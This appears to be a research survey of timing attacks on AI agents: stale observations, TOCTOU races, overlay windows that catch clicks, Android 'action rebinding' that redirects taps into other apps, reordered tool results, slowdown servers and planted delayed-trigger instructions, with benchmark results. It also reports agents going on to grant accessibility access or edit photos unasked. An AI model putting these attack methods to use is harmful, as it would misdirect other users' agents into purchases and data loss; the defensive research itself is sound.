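# Attacks on the timing of AI agents' actions, and the defences against them

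## How an agent acts in time, and what an attacker can change

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It observes part of its environment, decides on a next step, acts through a screen or software tools, and observes again. Each turn of the loop often takes several seconds, and web pages, files and other programs keep changing while the model computes. A timing attack exploits this delay. The attacker changes the environment before the agent's action takes effect, the order in which information reaches the agent, or how long its work takes, often without telling it anything false. Operating-system programmers have known one form of the problem, the race condition, for decades, but research on it in agents is recent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers on the layer where agents' decisions become actions on a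 machine. Only two dealt mainly with this kind of race, and the older dated from 2025.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a train ticket if it costs less than 50 euros. The agent's software captures the booking page as a screenshot or as a text version of the page's structure. The capture shows a fare of 45 euros and a button marked "Buy". The software sends the capture to the model, which chooses an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The software passes the click to the browser, the browser applies it to whatever is at that point by then, and the railway's server processes the order. The software then captures the page again so that the model can check what happened.

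The observation-to-action gap runs from the capture to the moment the action takes effect, and lasts several seconds in published measurements. The capture is already slightly old when it reaches the model. Inference, the model's computation of an answer, usually takes much longer. In *Atomicity for Agents*, a study of agents that operate web browsers, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the whole problem to inference time, since a single decision can involve several prompts, a long context and calls to auxiliary tools. Delivering the click takes a little more time, and so does the operation it starts. Latency is the time between a request and its result, which for agents is mostly the time the model needs to decide.

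If a fare rises from 45 to 70 euros between the agent's reading of the page and its click, the agent buys at 70. If a banner loads during that time and pushes the page down, the click lands on something else. The banner has changed the action's binding, which is the specific button, file or value that the action refers to in a given state. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) splits a step into four events to locate such failures: the environment changes, an observation becomes available, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. Steps with the same total delay can fail for different reasons. If the banner appears before the decision is final, the agent could still correct the click by checking the page again, but if it appears while the click is on its way, revising the decision can't help.

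### Tool calls

Many agents work through tool calls instead of looking at a screen. A tool call is the model's request for software to run an operation and return the result. The model never runs anything itself, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool's name and arguments, and the application runs the operation and sends back the output. The model then either replies to the user or makes another call. Each call adds at least one round trip.

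A ticket agent of this kind might use one tool to look up the fare and another to buy the ticket. The fare can change between the result of the lookup and the start of the purchase, while the model reads the fare and decides whether to buy. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the first study of such races in agents, defines the vulnerability by this interval between a call that reads a state and a later call that assumes the state still holds.

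Models can also request several calls in one turn, which OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, refers to as parallel function calling. An agent comparing fares from three railways would query all three at once to save time. The application can wait for all three fares before giving them to the model, or it can pass each one on as it arrives. In the second case, how quickly each railway's server responds determines the order in which the model reads the fares.

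### The classical file race

Security researchers use the name time of check to time of use (TOCTOU) for the general flaw in which something changes after a program checks it and before the program uses it. The standard account is Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), whose main example comes from the Unix operating system.

Some Unix programs run with an administrator's rights, whoever starts them. When such a program saves data to a file that the user names, it should write only where the user could write without its help. It therefore checks whether the user may change the file with that name, then opens the file by name and writes to it. Between the check and the opening, an attacker running the program can remove the harmless file and make its name point to the system's password file. The program then writes the attacker's data into the password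 file. The check and the opening both work correctly, but the name refers to a different file by the time the program opens it. Bishop and Dilger report this flaw in several versions of xterm, a terminal program.

In their analysis, an exploitable race needs two conditions. The programming condition is an interval between two operations, the second of which assumes that the result of the first still holds. The environmental condition is that an attacker can make that assumption false during the interval. If the file is in a directory that only trusted users can alter, the interval still exists, but no attacker can use it. An agent that checks something and then acts on it meets the programming condition almost automatically, because inference takes place between the check and the action. Attacks on agents differ mostly in who can change something during that interval and what they can change.

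One classical remedy is for a program to do all its work on a file through a file descriptor, which it receives when it opens the file. Unix looks up a path name afresh each time a program uses it, but a descriptor refers directly to the opened file, and no other process can redirect it. The program therefore works on the same file throughout. Using a descriptor does not fully settle whether access is permitted, though, because on Unix the right to reach a file depends partly on the directories along its path, and the ordinary calls that take a descriptor do not check those directories.

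The other remedy is an atomic operation, in which the check and the action form one step that nothing can interrupt. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, point out that a single Unix system call is atomic but a sequence of calls is not. The simplest fix they saw was to add an option to the call that opens files, so that the system would check the user's own permissions as it opened the file.

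Dean and Hu proved that a program cannot replace such an operation with repeated checks if permission checks work only on names, no check also returns a stable reference, and the attacker can win every race. In any sequence of calls that contains *n* permission checks, the attacker can put a permitted file in place just before each check and put the forbidden one back just after it. Every check then examines the permitted file and every other call operates on the same forbidden file, so the program has no inconsistency to detect. The same argument applies to anything that a program cannot check and acquire in one step.

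The assumption that the attacker always wins is a strong one for ordinary software. After careful tuning, Dean and Hu won the race only 14 times in a million attempts on a 500 MHz machine, probably because a process on a single processor tends to run for tens of milliseconds without interruption, long enough to finish both calls. They proposed a defence that relied on these low odds by making the attacker win many races in a row. A year later, a reply with the same title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005), broke that scheme and a randomised version of it. Agents give an attacker far more time. A program can draw a new window in tens of milliseconds, as Xu (2026) notes in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, and the agent will go on computing for seconds.

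Neither remedy transfers easily to a screen. A click at a screen position behaves like a path name, since the system delivers it to whatever is there when it arrives. In *Mind the Gap* (not Lilienthal and Hong's similarly titled paper), Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that Android agents have no way to tie a click to a particular app or component. An atomic operation would require the page to stay unchanged while the model decides. According to Jiang and colleagues, browsers offer outside programs no standard way to arrange that. On a desktop, it would mean freezing the whole operating system, which Xu rules out because it would break running applications.

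Developers can do more to shorten the gap between checking the fare and buying the ticket when an agent uses tool calls. They can write a single tool that looks up the fare and buys the ticket only if the price is below the limit, with no model inference in between. OpenAI already advises developers to merge functions that always run in sequence, though its aim is to reduce the model's work. A short interval remains inside the tool between the check and the purchase, unless the railway's server does both in one step.

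### Four things an attacker may control

The attacker's most direct target is the state during the gap. On the web, the attacker needs only a page that the agent visits, perhaps through a search result or an advertisement. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the site's content, scripts and server responses but does not touch the agent, its prompt or the local machine. They also require that the page still work normally for a human visitor. On a phone, the attacker uses an ordinary app on the same device. In Qian and colleagues' attack, this app has none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, but it can draw in its own window and bring another app to the front, as Android allows any app to do. On a desktop, Xu assumes a program running with the user's normal rights in the same session, such as a malicious application or a compromised software component. Where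 the agent works through tools, the attacker needs some way to alter the file, calendar or record that the agent has just read.

An agent adds more to the attacker's power in some of these positions than in others. A hostile program on a desktop can often read the user's files and send clicks by itself, so the agent may add little. Android isolates apps from each other, so an app that cannot send text messages itself can gain more by getting the agent to send them. A web page gains in a similar way, because it could never press a button on the user's behalf without the agent.

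An attacker may instead control the order of results, which requires a place on the infrastructure that runs the agent's parallel calls. *ChronosAttack* (Moafi and Vashagh, 2026) defines the attacker as any component that can slow a call down or rearrange the queue of finished calls: a neighbour competing for disk or processor time, a slow data source, or the scheduler itself. This attacker can only add delay, and only up to the point where the software would treat the call as failed. It cannot alter, add, remove, duplicate or speed up a result. The ticket agent would therefore receive three genuine fares, in an order the attacker chose. Someone who only competes for disk time controls that order much less precisely than someone who runs the scheduler, although the formal model treats the two alike.

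Whoever operates a tool that an agent calls can make the agent's work take longer. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker operates a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The attacker cannot alter the model, the user's request or the rest of the agent's software, and has to wait until the agent calls the tool in the normal course of a task. This is a slowdown attack, in which the agent spends more time or computation but its answer stays correct. If the extra work falls between a check and the action that depends on it, the state that was checked also has more time to change.

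Finally, an attacker may choose when an instruction takes effect by planting one that stays inactive until a delayed trigger, which is some later event or time. This requires little access. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), the attacker can place one or two documents in a collection that the agent searches, but cannot watch the agent run or edit its memory directly. The instruction has to be stored somewhere until the trigger occurs, and *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) lists the current session, long-term memory, a skill that the agent has written for itself, the file system and a scheduled job as possible places. The trigger can be a harmless request from the agent's owner, the agent's own loop, or an outside event such as a timer.

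### Timing attacks and content attacks

A content attack alters what the agent reads. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output. According to Qian and colleagues, prompt injection targets the agent's decision, while a change of state between observation and action leaves the decision sound, given what the agent saw, but changes what the action affects. Rashidi similarly separates what a model is persuaded to decide from what happens once the decision reaches the machine, and attributes stale-state races to a wider habit of checking something once and trusting it from then on.

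A filter that inspects everything the agent reads could, in principle, stop any content attack, but it cannot catch a button that moves after the agent has looked. It also cannot catch reordered tool results, because each result is authentic. Moafi and Vashagh observe that an integrity check on the outputs will pass.

Slowdown attacks do not fit the division well. In the one that Zhou and colleagues describe, the server slows the agent by rewording text that the agent reads, so the attack affects timing but its method is that of a content attack. A server that simply answered late would not need to reword anything.

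Delayed instructions are even harder to classify, because the attack needs both elements. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) require that the harm occur only in a later interaction than the one that plants the instruction. The test procedure in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* is stricter about what may carry over between the two. It runs four separate sessions, one to plant the instruction, two harmless ones and one to trigger it, and discards the conversation after each. Otherwise the agent could read the instruction in its conversation history, and the attack would be ordinary prompt injection with a delay.

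A content filter might catch the planted text when it arrives. By the time the text takes effect, the user may be asking for something unrelated, such as a train ticket. Li and colleagues point out that the agent need not observe anything hostile while serving that request. In that case, a filter that checks only the current request finds nothing wrong. The defender has to examine what the agent stores or what it later retrieves, and checking the booking page again or listing the fares in a fixed order doesn't do that.

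## The gap between observing and acting

Much can change on a booking page in a few seconds without affecting the ticket agent. A clock advances, one advertisement gives way to another, or a counter shows two more people looking at the same train. A useful definition of the timing flaw has to separate these changes from the ones that alter what the agent's click does. Jiang and colleagues do so by comparing two moments. The check time is when the agent's software captures the page, and the use time is when the page receives the chosen action. Let *s*₁ be the state of the page at the check time and *s*₂ its state at the use time. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the binding of an action *a* in a state *s*. The flaw occurs when

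*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂).

The action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen, stays the same between observing and acting, but what it refers to has changed.

A change of state alone would be far too weak a condition, since almost every live page would meet it. When only the clock has advanced, the click still refers to the "Buy" button and to a fare of 45 euros, so the agent does what it decided to do. The late banner and the fare increase both meet the full condition, the first by changing the element under the click and the second by changing the price that the click accepts. (Strictly, the inequality between the states is redundant, because one action can have two bindings only in two different states.)

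The binding also depends on how the agent addresses its target. If the agent identifies the button by its place in the page's structure instead of its screen position, it will usually still reach the button after the banner loads, or get an error if the button has gone. This doesn't protect it from a change in price, so it will still pay the higher fare.

Other definitions differ in which changes they count. Qian and colleagues use the term visual atomicity for the assumption that the screen stays the same from the agent's observation until its action. Read literally, this assumption fails even if only the clock on the screen changes. Xu counts a violation only if an element under the attacker's control has replaced the intended one at the point of the click. This excludes the fare and also accidents, such as an incoming call that makes an agent's tap on "send" answer the phone.

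Expiring login codes are harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues include them among the changes an attacker can exploit, but the agent types the same digits into the same field whether or not the code has expired, and only the server's response differs. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a stale action as one that was valid on the screen the agent observed but is no longer valid on the screen that receives it. An expired code fits this definition easily, but a click that was wrong from the start does not, because no change of screen caused the mistake.

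### Four events in one step

The gap runs from the check time to the use time. Chen and Wang record four events that show where in the gap an action goes wrong: the change in the environment, the observation, the commitment (when the decision becomes final) and the application's receipt of the action.

Four kinds of failure follow from the order of these events. The agent *misses* evidence that disappears before the next observation, such as a notice that opens and closes between two screenshots. Its action is *stale* if the agent commits to it based on an older observation when newer evidence was available. The action is *invalidated* if it was right at commitment but a change makes it wrong before it reaches the application. It is *late* if it arrives after the opportunity has closed, such as after a seat reservation expires.

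The remedies differ too. An agent that keeps taking screenshots while its model computes will miss less, but its action can still be stale if the model doesn't receive the new screenshots until the next step. Delivering actions faster helps keep them from being invalidated, but preventing late actions requires shortening the whole process.

These failures can have the same total delay, as in two of Chen and Wang's runs where the agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. Both clicks took 400 milliseconds from observation to receipt, and both failed. In one run, the notification was still there when the software committed the click but vanished before the click arrived, so faster delivery might have let the click succeed. In the other, the notification had gone before the software committed the click, but the agent's latest observation still showed it, so the agent needed a more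 recent view of the screen.

*The World Won't Wait* (2026) tests agents in games that keep running while the agents choose a move. It distinguishes response latency, the time from the observation to the model's response, from action age, the time from the observation to the moment the game applies the action. The two differ when a response has to wait for the next tick of the game's clock. A quick response can therefore still produce an old action, which matters because the outcome depends on the game's state when the action takes effect.

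### The same task with and without a running clock

Chen and Wang built a test bed, ChronotopeGym, in which they control when each event happens. In its five small tasks, the agent has to click a notification before it disappears, click a balloon that drifts across the screen, type a login code that may expire, click a button that a late banner pushes down, or trade on a signal that can reverse. Each agent first had to pass the relevant task with the screen frozen, so that a basic inability to do the task would not count as a timing failure.

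The tasks run under three conditions. In Paused, the task is frozen while the agent computes. In Live, the screen and the task both keep changing. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in Live, at the same times, but an action that was right for the first observation still counts as correct. A drop in performance from Paused to Replay would mean that the changing images themselves disturb the agent. A drop from Replay to Live means that the task moved on before the agent's action arrived.

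One agent, which used separate models to plan and to locate targets on the screen, succeeded in 96% of Replay trials but 29% of Live trials. It received the same evidence at the same times in both, so the difference came from changes in the task rather than trouble reading a moving screen.

An agent using Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification closed after 4 seconds. On the balloon and trading tasks, the agent met the deadline, but its success rate still fell from 100% to 0% because the balloon, moving at 8 pixels a second, had drifted away from the chosen point and the trading signal had reversed after 2 seconds. Chen and Wang then kept the model call and the commitment and receipt times the same, and changed only which screenshot supplied the click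 position. At 4 to 16 pixels a second, clicks aimed at the balloon's original position always missed, while clicks aimed at its latest observed position always hit.

Each of these Qwen results comes from 100 trials, but the tasks were simple and the experimenters chose when and how fast things changed. The scores of 0% and 100% are good evidence of the mechanism, but they don't estimate how often agents fail on ordinary websites.

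Most established benchmarks would not have exposed these failures. Some use recorded screens, on which nothing changes. OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, runs on a live machine but, according to Chen and Wang, does not penalise late actions. Su and colleagues found that its official agent scripts wait between 0 and 10 seconds after each action, and the longer waits give the screen ample time to settle. Newer benchmarks make time part of the task. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) pairs each of 100 real-time minigames with a version that does not run in real time, and varies how long the agent has to respond. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) includes cinema bookings in which the available seats change while the agent chooses.

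### How long the gap lasts

Direct measurements of the gap are few, and most come from small samples.

| Source and date | Setting | Model | Sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, January 2026 | Android phone | qwen3-vl-plus; AutoGLM-Phone-9B for one agent | Five agents, three tasks each, ten trials | Task averages of 4.18 to 15.43 s |
| Xu, April 2026 | Ubuntu desktop | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ten OSWorld tasks | Mean 6.51 s, SD 3.59, range 3.18 to 13.23 s |
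| Xu, April 2026 | One checkout page | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 trials | Mean 4.06 s, SD 0.52 |
| Chen and Wang, November 2026 | Disappearing notification | Qwen3.8-27B | 100 trials | 5.3 s |

Xu's desktop mean is given to two decimal places, but with ten tasks and such a large standard deviation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 9 seconds. Su and colleagues were still citing the figure in November. Much of the spread seems to come from differences between tasks, since the standard deviation on a single checkout page was only half a second. That consistency could help an attacker predict the gap.

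On Android, the agent's design made a large difference to the gap, even with the same model. With qwen3-vl-plus, mobiagent averaged about 5.5 seconds and Mobile-Agent-v3 between 11 and 15 seconds. For browser agents, Jiang and colleagues put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds, but they give this as a general range, not their own measurement.

Studies from autumn 2026 allow rough estimates of this gap for newer models. In Su and colleagues' tests on OSWorld, an agent running MiMo-V2.6-Flash took 666 seconds per task, including 197 seconds outside the model at 6.9 seconds per step. These figures imply about 29 steps per task, each with about 16 seconds of model time. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting finished an OSWorld task in 89.5 seconds on average and sent its actions in about six batches. Subtracting the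 desktop's time leaves at most 13 seconds per batch, including any waits the agent requested. The methods differ too much to show a trend, but neither estimate suggests that newer models have closed the gap.

The network is not the main cause of the delay either. *PastForward* (2026) examined an agent whose model ran on the phone itself (a Galaxy S26 Ultra) in 17 tasks across four apps. Inference still took 77% of each step's time, and the rest was spent carrying out the action and waiting for the screen to settle.

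A long gap does harm only when something relevant changes during it. Su and colleagues estimated how often that happens without an attacker. On 100 OSWorld tasks, each run three times, they classed 17.4% of MiMo-V2.6-Flash's steps and 17.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's as stale. In one game from another benchmark, an agent spent 5.8 seconds producing a click on a cyan swatch. The swatches rotated in the meantime, so the click would have hit an orange one.

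The percentages probably overstate the harm, because Su and colleagues calculated them from changes on the screen. The MiMo agent completed 66% of its tasks despite an average of about five stale actions in each. Su and colleagues also ran it with a small second model that monitored the screen and discarded a click if its target seemed to have gone. The second model discarded only about three clicks in 100 tasks, although more than two actions per task still counted as stale. Either it missed most of the misdirected clicks, or most of the changes did not matter.

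### Correct but late

Some opportunities close faster than these agents can respond. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a prompt asks for one of three keys and closes after a set time. The ordinary agent, running on the open model Holo-3.1-35B-A3B, took a median of 567 milliseconds to get from a screenshot to a keypress. If the prompt stayed open for 600 milliseconds, the agent could easily choose the right key and press it too late.

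Dong and colleagues suspected that the agent lost this time generating its response, so they moved most of that work earlier. Before the prompt appeared, the same model wrote a short plan with a response for each possible prompt. It then only had to name the matching branch of the plan, which took about 325 milliseconds. With a window of 650 milliseconds, successes rose from 21 to 33 out of 42 trials. With a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a window of 600 milliseconds, the success rate rose from 34% to 78% over 126 paired trials.

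Anticipation alone did not help. An agent that predicted two steps ahead but still generated a full response after the prompt appeared failed every trial. So did an agent that prepared a sequence of keypresses in advance and pressed them without checking which key the prompt requested.

The plan helps only within a narrow range of deadlines. At 700 milliseconds, which Dong and colleagues originally chose for their main comparison, the ordinary agent succeeded nearly every time and the plan made no significant difference. A small change in the agent's speed can also decide the result. In a version with five possible keys, the ordinary agent met a 900-millisecond deadline in half of the calibration trials. By the main run, its responses were about 100 milliseconds faster, and it succeeded in all 42 trials.

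The plan also takes time to write and depends on foreseeing the right response. Writing it took about two seconds, and the planning agent never succeeded when the prompt appeared within one second of the start. On 39 tasks from an outside benchmark, the planning agent solved six and the ordinary agent seven. The tasks that only the planning agent solved involved dashboards where the right response was foreseeable. The tasks that only the ordinary agent solved required several steps in sequence, or a value or screen position that was not yet known when the model wrote the plan.

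To see how common such short deadlines are, Dong and colleagues collected 19 documented time limits. Double-clicks and startup hotkeys on fast-booting computers allow barely enough time for an ordinary agent, or too little. Pop-up messages usually stay on screen for 1 to 10 seconds, while one-time codes and login approvals allow 10 seconds or more. An agent that responds in half a second would meet most of the longer limits, but one that takes 10 seconds per step would miss many of the pop-ups.

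### What a faster model would change

Faster responses can keep an agent from acting too late. Chen and Wang built a controller that cut the response time of Qwen3.8-27B by 85.5%, mainly by having the model generate less text. With an 8-second deadline, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. With a 1-second deadline, neither their controller nor the one they compared it with succeeded.

A changed binding is a different problem from a missed deadline. In Dong and colleagues' test, the right key stayed the same for as long as the prompt was open, so a correct response only had to arrive in time. A fare or a button can change well before any deadline. A faster model makes an accidental mismatch less likely, but any gap leaves some chance of one. Suppose that relevant changes occur at random, once a minute on average. The chance of at least one during a gap of *g* seconds is then 1 − e^(−*g*/60),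 which is about 10% for 6.5 seconds and about 1% for 0.57 seconds.

An attacker can deliberately time a change to fall between the agent's observation and its click. With good timing, even half a second is long enough to draw a new window. A shorter gap makes the timing harder, but the attacker still needs only one change within it.

Even if the model were instantaneous, observing and acting would still be two operations, and the page's scripts could run between them. When Jiang and colleagues added a check just before the click, about 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the click, with no inference in that interval. Dong and colleagues' planning agent likewise acts on an image that is about a third of a second old. A faster model would not combine observing and acting into one atomic step. That would require a browser or operating system that held the target still or refused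 a click if what it was bound to had changed.

An agent that finishes tasks sooner may not have a shorter gap, because it can save time by taking fewer steps. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash Preview finished OSWorld tasks in 268 seconds at medium reasoning effort and 492 seconds at low effort. It took 32.5 steps at medium effort and 56 at low effort, so the average time per step was similar, at 8.2 and 8.8 seconds.

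Agents can also save time by sending several actions in one response. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, to one action per response, the average task time rose from 127 to 183 seconds and the score stayed the same. But batching actions lengthens the gap for every action after the first. If the ticket agent chooses a seat, accepts the terms and clicks "Buy" in one batch, the last click is based on a screenshot taken before the first two.

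With faster screenshots, Aggarwal and colleagues reduced the desktop's share of each GPT-6 Astra task from 12.68 seconds to 0.34, but the average task time rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. Some screenshots now reached the agent before the application had responded to its last action. For example, after the agent opened a "Save As" dialog, it received a screenshot without the dialog and requested a new one 5.8 seconds later.

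## Changing the screen while the agent decides

A screenshot taken too early can mislead an agent by accident, as can the late banners and expired codes in Chen and Wang's tests. An attacker can mislead the agent on purpose by changing the screen between the agent's screenshot and its next action.

Jiang and colleagues built a page that changes the price of a plane ticket while an agent is deciding whether to buy it. The page first shows a price of $500, and the user has told the agent to buy the ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent captures the page, and while the model is still processing it, the price rises to $700. The agent then clicks the purchase button based on the old price. The next page does not display the new price, so the agent has no later chance to detect the change.

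Anyone who compared the model's reasoning with the screenshot would approve of the decision. The click reached the right button, but by then the ticket price had changed to $700. A more capable model would also have bought the ticket, because the price changed after the screenshot was taken.

### Layout, data and expiry

Jiang and colleagues sort the changes an attacker can make into three types. A layout change alters which elements are on the page or where they are. For example, a subscription pop-up may open over an article link, so that a click meant for the link lands on "Subscribe". A data change leaves the page looking much the same but alters a value the decision depended on, as with the ticket. An expiring state allows a step only for a limited time, such as entering a one-time password before it lapses.

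With a layout change, the attacker can choose what the agent presses or send it to another page designed to exploit it further. A data change gets the agent past a limit the user set, such as a maximum price or a minimum balance. Expiry mostly prevents the agent from finishing. If the agent retries whenever a code fails, it can go on indefinitely or lock the user out of the account.

To test all three, Jiang and colleagues built a nine-page benchmark called DynWeb and added five real websites. They ran ten popular open-source agents on all 14 cases.

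| Type of change | Built pages | Real websites | Agents that failed each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Pop-up over a link; rotating advertisements; advertisement that loads late and displaces an item | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 |
| Data | Ticket price; share price; number of items left; auction bid | Share price on Yahoo Finance; bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap; shared spreadsheet in Google Sheets | 10 of 10 |
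| Expiring state | One-time password; CAPTCHA (a puzzle to keep out software) with a countdown | None | 10 of 10 |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed all five layout cases but none of the data or expiry cases. The other seven agents, which include demonstration agents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, failed all 14 cases. In total, the agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case.

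These results show how widespread the flaw is, but not how likely a particular page visit is to go wrong. The pages built for the tests changed on fixed schedules, and the results record only whether the failure occurred for each agent in each case. When Jiang and colleagues later ran one of the agents ten times per case, they counted a case as a failure if any run failed. They scored only the mismatch and did not examine what an attacker might do with it.

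Some of the real websites are better evidence than others. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, the agent had to report a price that changes every few seconds, and it failed if the page showed a different price by the time it answered. A person who took ten seconds to write down the price of bitcoin would also fail, usually without any harm. The promotions on eBay and Amazon are better evidence, because the agent set out to open one promotion and opened another. Jiang and colleagues also describe the homepage of Forbes, where an advertisement loads late and partly covers the place where a reader would click to continue. None of these changes was an attack, so an attacker who owns a page can use changes that look like ordinary web design.

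### Why some agents resisted layout changes

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, the three agents that passed the layout cases, specify the element they want to click by its identifier or its place in the page's structure. When the pop-up covered the article link, their clicks still went to the link. Most of the other agents send the browser a screen position instead.

Midscene clicks by screen position, and it failed all five layout cases even though it reads the page's structure, which tells an agent more about the elements than a picture does. The other three agents were protected by how they acted, not by what they saw.

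Naming the element could not help when a price had changed or a code had expired. The button or field was still the right one, but the agent's reason for acting no longer held, and a reference to an element contains no information about that reason.

Even the protection against layout changes may be limited, despite the perfect score, because an attacker who controls a page can change its elements as well as move them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks on named elements can also go wrong if the page changes an element's identifier or visibility. Their five layout cases contained pop-ups, carousels and late-loading advertisements, which mostly move or cover elements. An attacker who knew that the agent addressed elements by name could leave a button in place and change what it did.

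### Redirecting a tap into another app

In the browser cases, the misdirected click stays on a page that the attacker controls, but on a phone it can land in someone else's app. Qian and colleagues call their version of this attack action rebinding.

The attack begins when a user asks the agent to do something ordinary in an app that the user doesn't know is malicious. In one example, the user wants to save a short note. The agent opens the notes app and sees the button for a new note. While the model is deciding to tap it, the notes app brings up a shopping app whose purchase button is in the same position, so the agent's tap buys something. The notes app isn't allowed to make purchases and never attempts one, but the agent can tap in any app.

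For this to work, the attacker must know where the target button will appear and roughly how long the agent will take. Qian and colleagues assume the attacker can learn both beforehand on a similar phone. The agent must also respond to the malicious app's screen with the expected tap, which five agents did in 87.5 to 100% of trials.

Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents on 15 attack tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app, taking a photo and deleting files. Eight tasks needed a single redirected tap, and seven needed a sequence. Single redirected taps succeeded 100% of the time with every agent. The agent doesn't check which app is in front before it taps, and the gap before the tap lasts several times longer than Android needs to switch apps, so little else can go wrong once the attacker has the position and timing right.

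Complete tasks were slightly harder, and some agents could not attempt the online purchase at all.

| Agent | Attack tasks that succeeded | How often the agent returned to the malicious app by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Droidrun | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| mobile-use | 14 of 14 | 45.7% |
| mobiagent | 13 of 14 | 100% |
| AutoGLM | 13 of 15 | 45.7% |
| AppAgent | 10 of 15 | Not reported |

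The failures had more to do with details of the agents and the screen than with any precaution. AppAgent, for example, chooses its targets from a list of on-screen elements. That list omits notifications, which the longer attacks relied on to bring some agents back to the malicious app. In the file-deletion task, the notification covered the delete button, so the attack failed with mobiagent and AutoGLM. Qian and colleagues also chose target apps that keep their state in the background, and ran most of the tests on one model of phone. The longer attacks could succeed less often with other apps and screens.

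An earlier Android test, *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (2025), had much lower success rates. Its attacker sent text messages whose notifications appeared while the agent was reasoning. Across 15 combinations of agent and model on 61 tasks, the attack succeeded in 5 to 26% of cases. It mostly disrupted the agent's work. GPT-4o completed 53 to 61% of tasks without the attack, depending on the agent, and 31 to 34% with it. A notification can get in the way of a tap, but its sender has little control over the rest of the screen, whereas Qian and colleagues' attacker can replace the whole screen with an app of its choice.

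The notifications also contained misleading text, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate. Two weak models completed more tasks under attack when used with one of the agents, apparently because the text led them to stop repeating the same actions.

### When persistence helps the attacker

A single misdirected tap seldom completes a complicated operation, so the attacker needs the agent to return to the malicious app and decide on another tap to redirect. Many agents return to the app on their own.

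After the first tap, the agent takes a new screenshot and finds itself in the wrong app. Designers build agents to recover from such errors and carry on with the task, because they expect slow loading or stray pop-ups to cause them. In Qian and colleagues' tests, one agent found Google Photos on the screen, concluded that the intended app had failed to open, and went back to the home screen to open it again. The intended app was the malicious one, so it could then show another harmless-looking screen and redirect the next tap. Meanwhile, Android had kept the target app as the agent left it, with the operation half finished.

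Three agents returned to the malicious app every time. Two returned in fewer than half of the trials because they preferred to press the back button, which does not always lead to the previous app, and not because they suspected that something was wrong.

Restricting an agent to certain apps made this behaviour more reliable. If an agent may use only the notes app and a shopping app suddenly appears, it treats the change as an error and takes the shortest route back, often by relaunching the notes app directly. The restriction influences where the agent tries to work, but the phone still delivers a tap to whichever app is in front. A rule that blocked taps whenever a forbidden app was on the screen would prevent that. Qian and colleagues demonstrate the effect with an example but do not compare success rates with and without the restriction, so its size is unknown. They also note that safety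 measures which make an agent pause before acting give the attacker more time.

An agent that sticks to its task is harder to mislead with prompt injection. In this attack, however, that persistence leads the agent to return from the wrong screen and tap again, which gives the attacker another chance. The agent cannot tell from the wrong screen that it was attacked, because an attack and a glitch look the same afterwards.

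Sometimes the attacker had to redirect only one tap, and the agent then took further unwanted actions on its own. Android deliberately requires several steps to give an app access to its accessibility services, which let one app read and operate others. When the malicious app opened the relevant settings page, agents often completed the remaining steps themselves, assuming that the app needed the access to work. Agents that landed in a photo editor similarly cropped pictures or applied filters without being asked. An agent that checked whether the new screen was relevant to the user's request might have stopped.

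Confirmation dialogs gave some protection, but when the malicious app first made the dialog seem relevant to the task, agents approved it in 30 to 100% of trials, depending on the agent.

### One button, three models

Xu tested three attacks against desktop agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus. In the window attack, the agent takes a screenshot of an ordinary checkout page, then a previously hidden window appears over the order button and receives the click. In the page attack, the attacker adds an invisible layer that catches the click and sends the web page's form to the attacker's address. In the full-screen attack, a new window covers the whole screen. Each percentage comes from 45 trials.

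| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window over the order button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible layer in the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Window over the full screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

The results in the top row depend on where each model clicks, so they don't show that Qwen3.6-plus is immune or that Claude Opus 4.6 is the most vulnerable. Xu placed the window where Claude expected the button to be. GPT-4o estimated a position about 50 pixels lower, so only some of its clicks hit the window. Qwen3.6-plus clicked 5 to 20 pixels below the window's bottom edge every time. According to Xu, the window covered the order button. If it covered the whole button, the clicks that missed the window would have missed the button too, and Qwen3.6-plus escaped the attack only because its clicks could not have placed the order.

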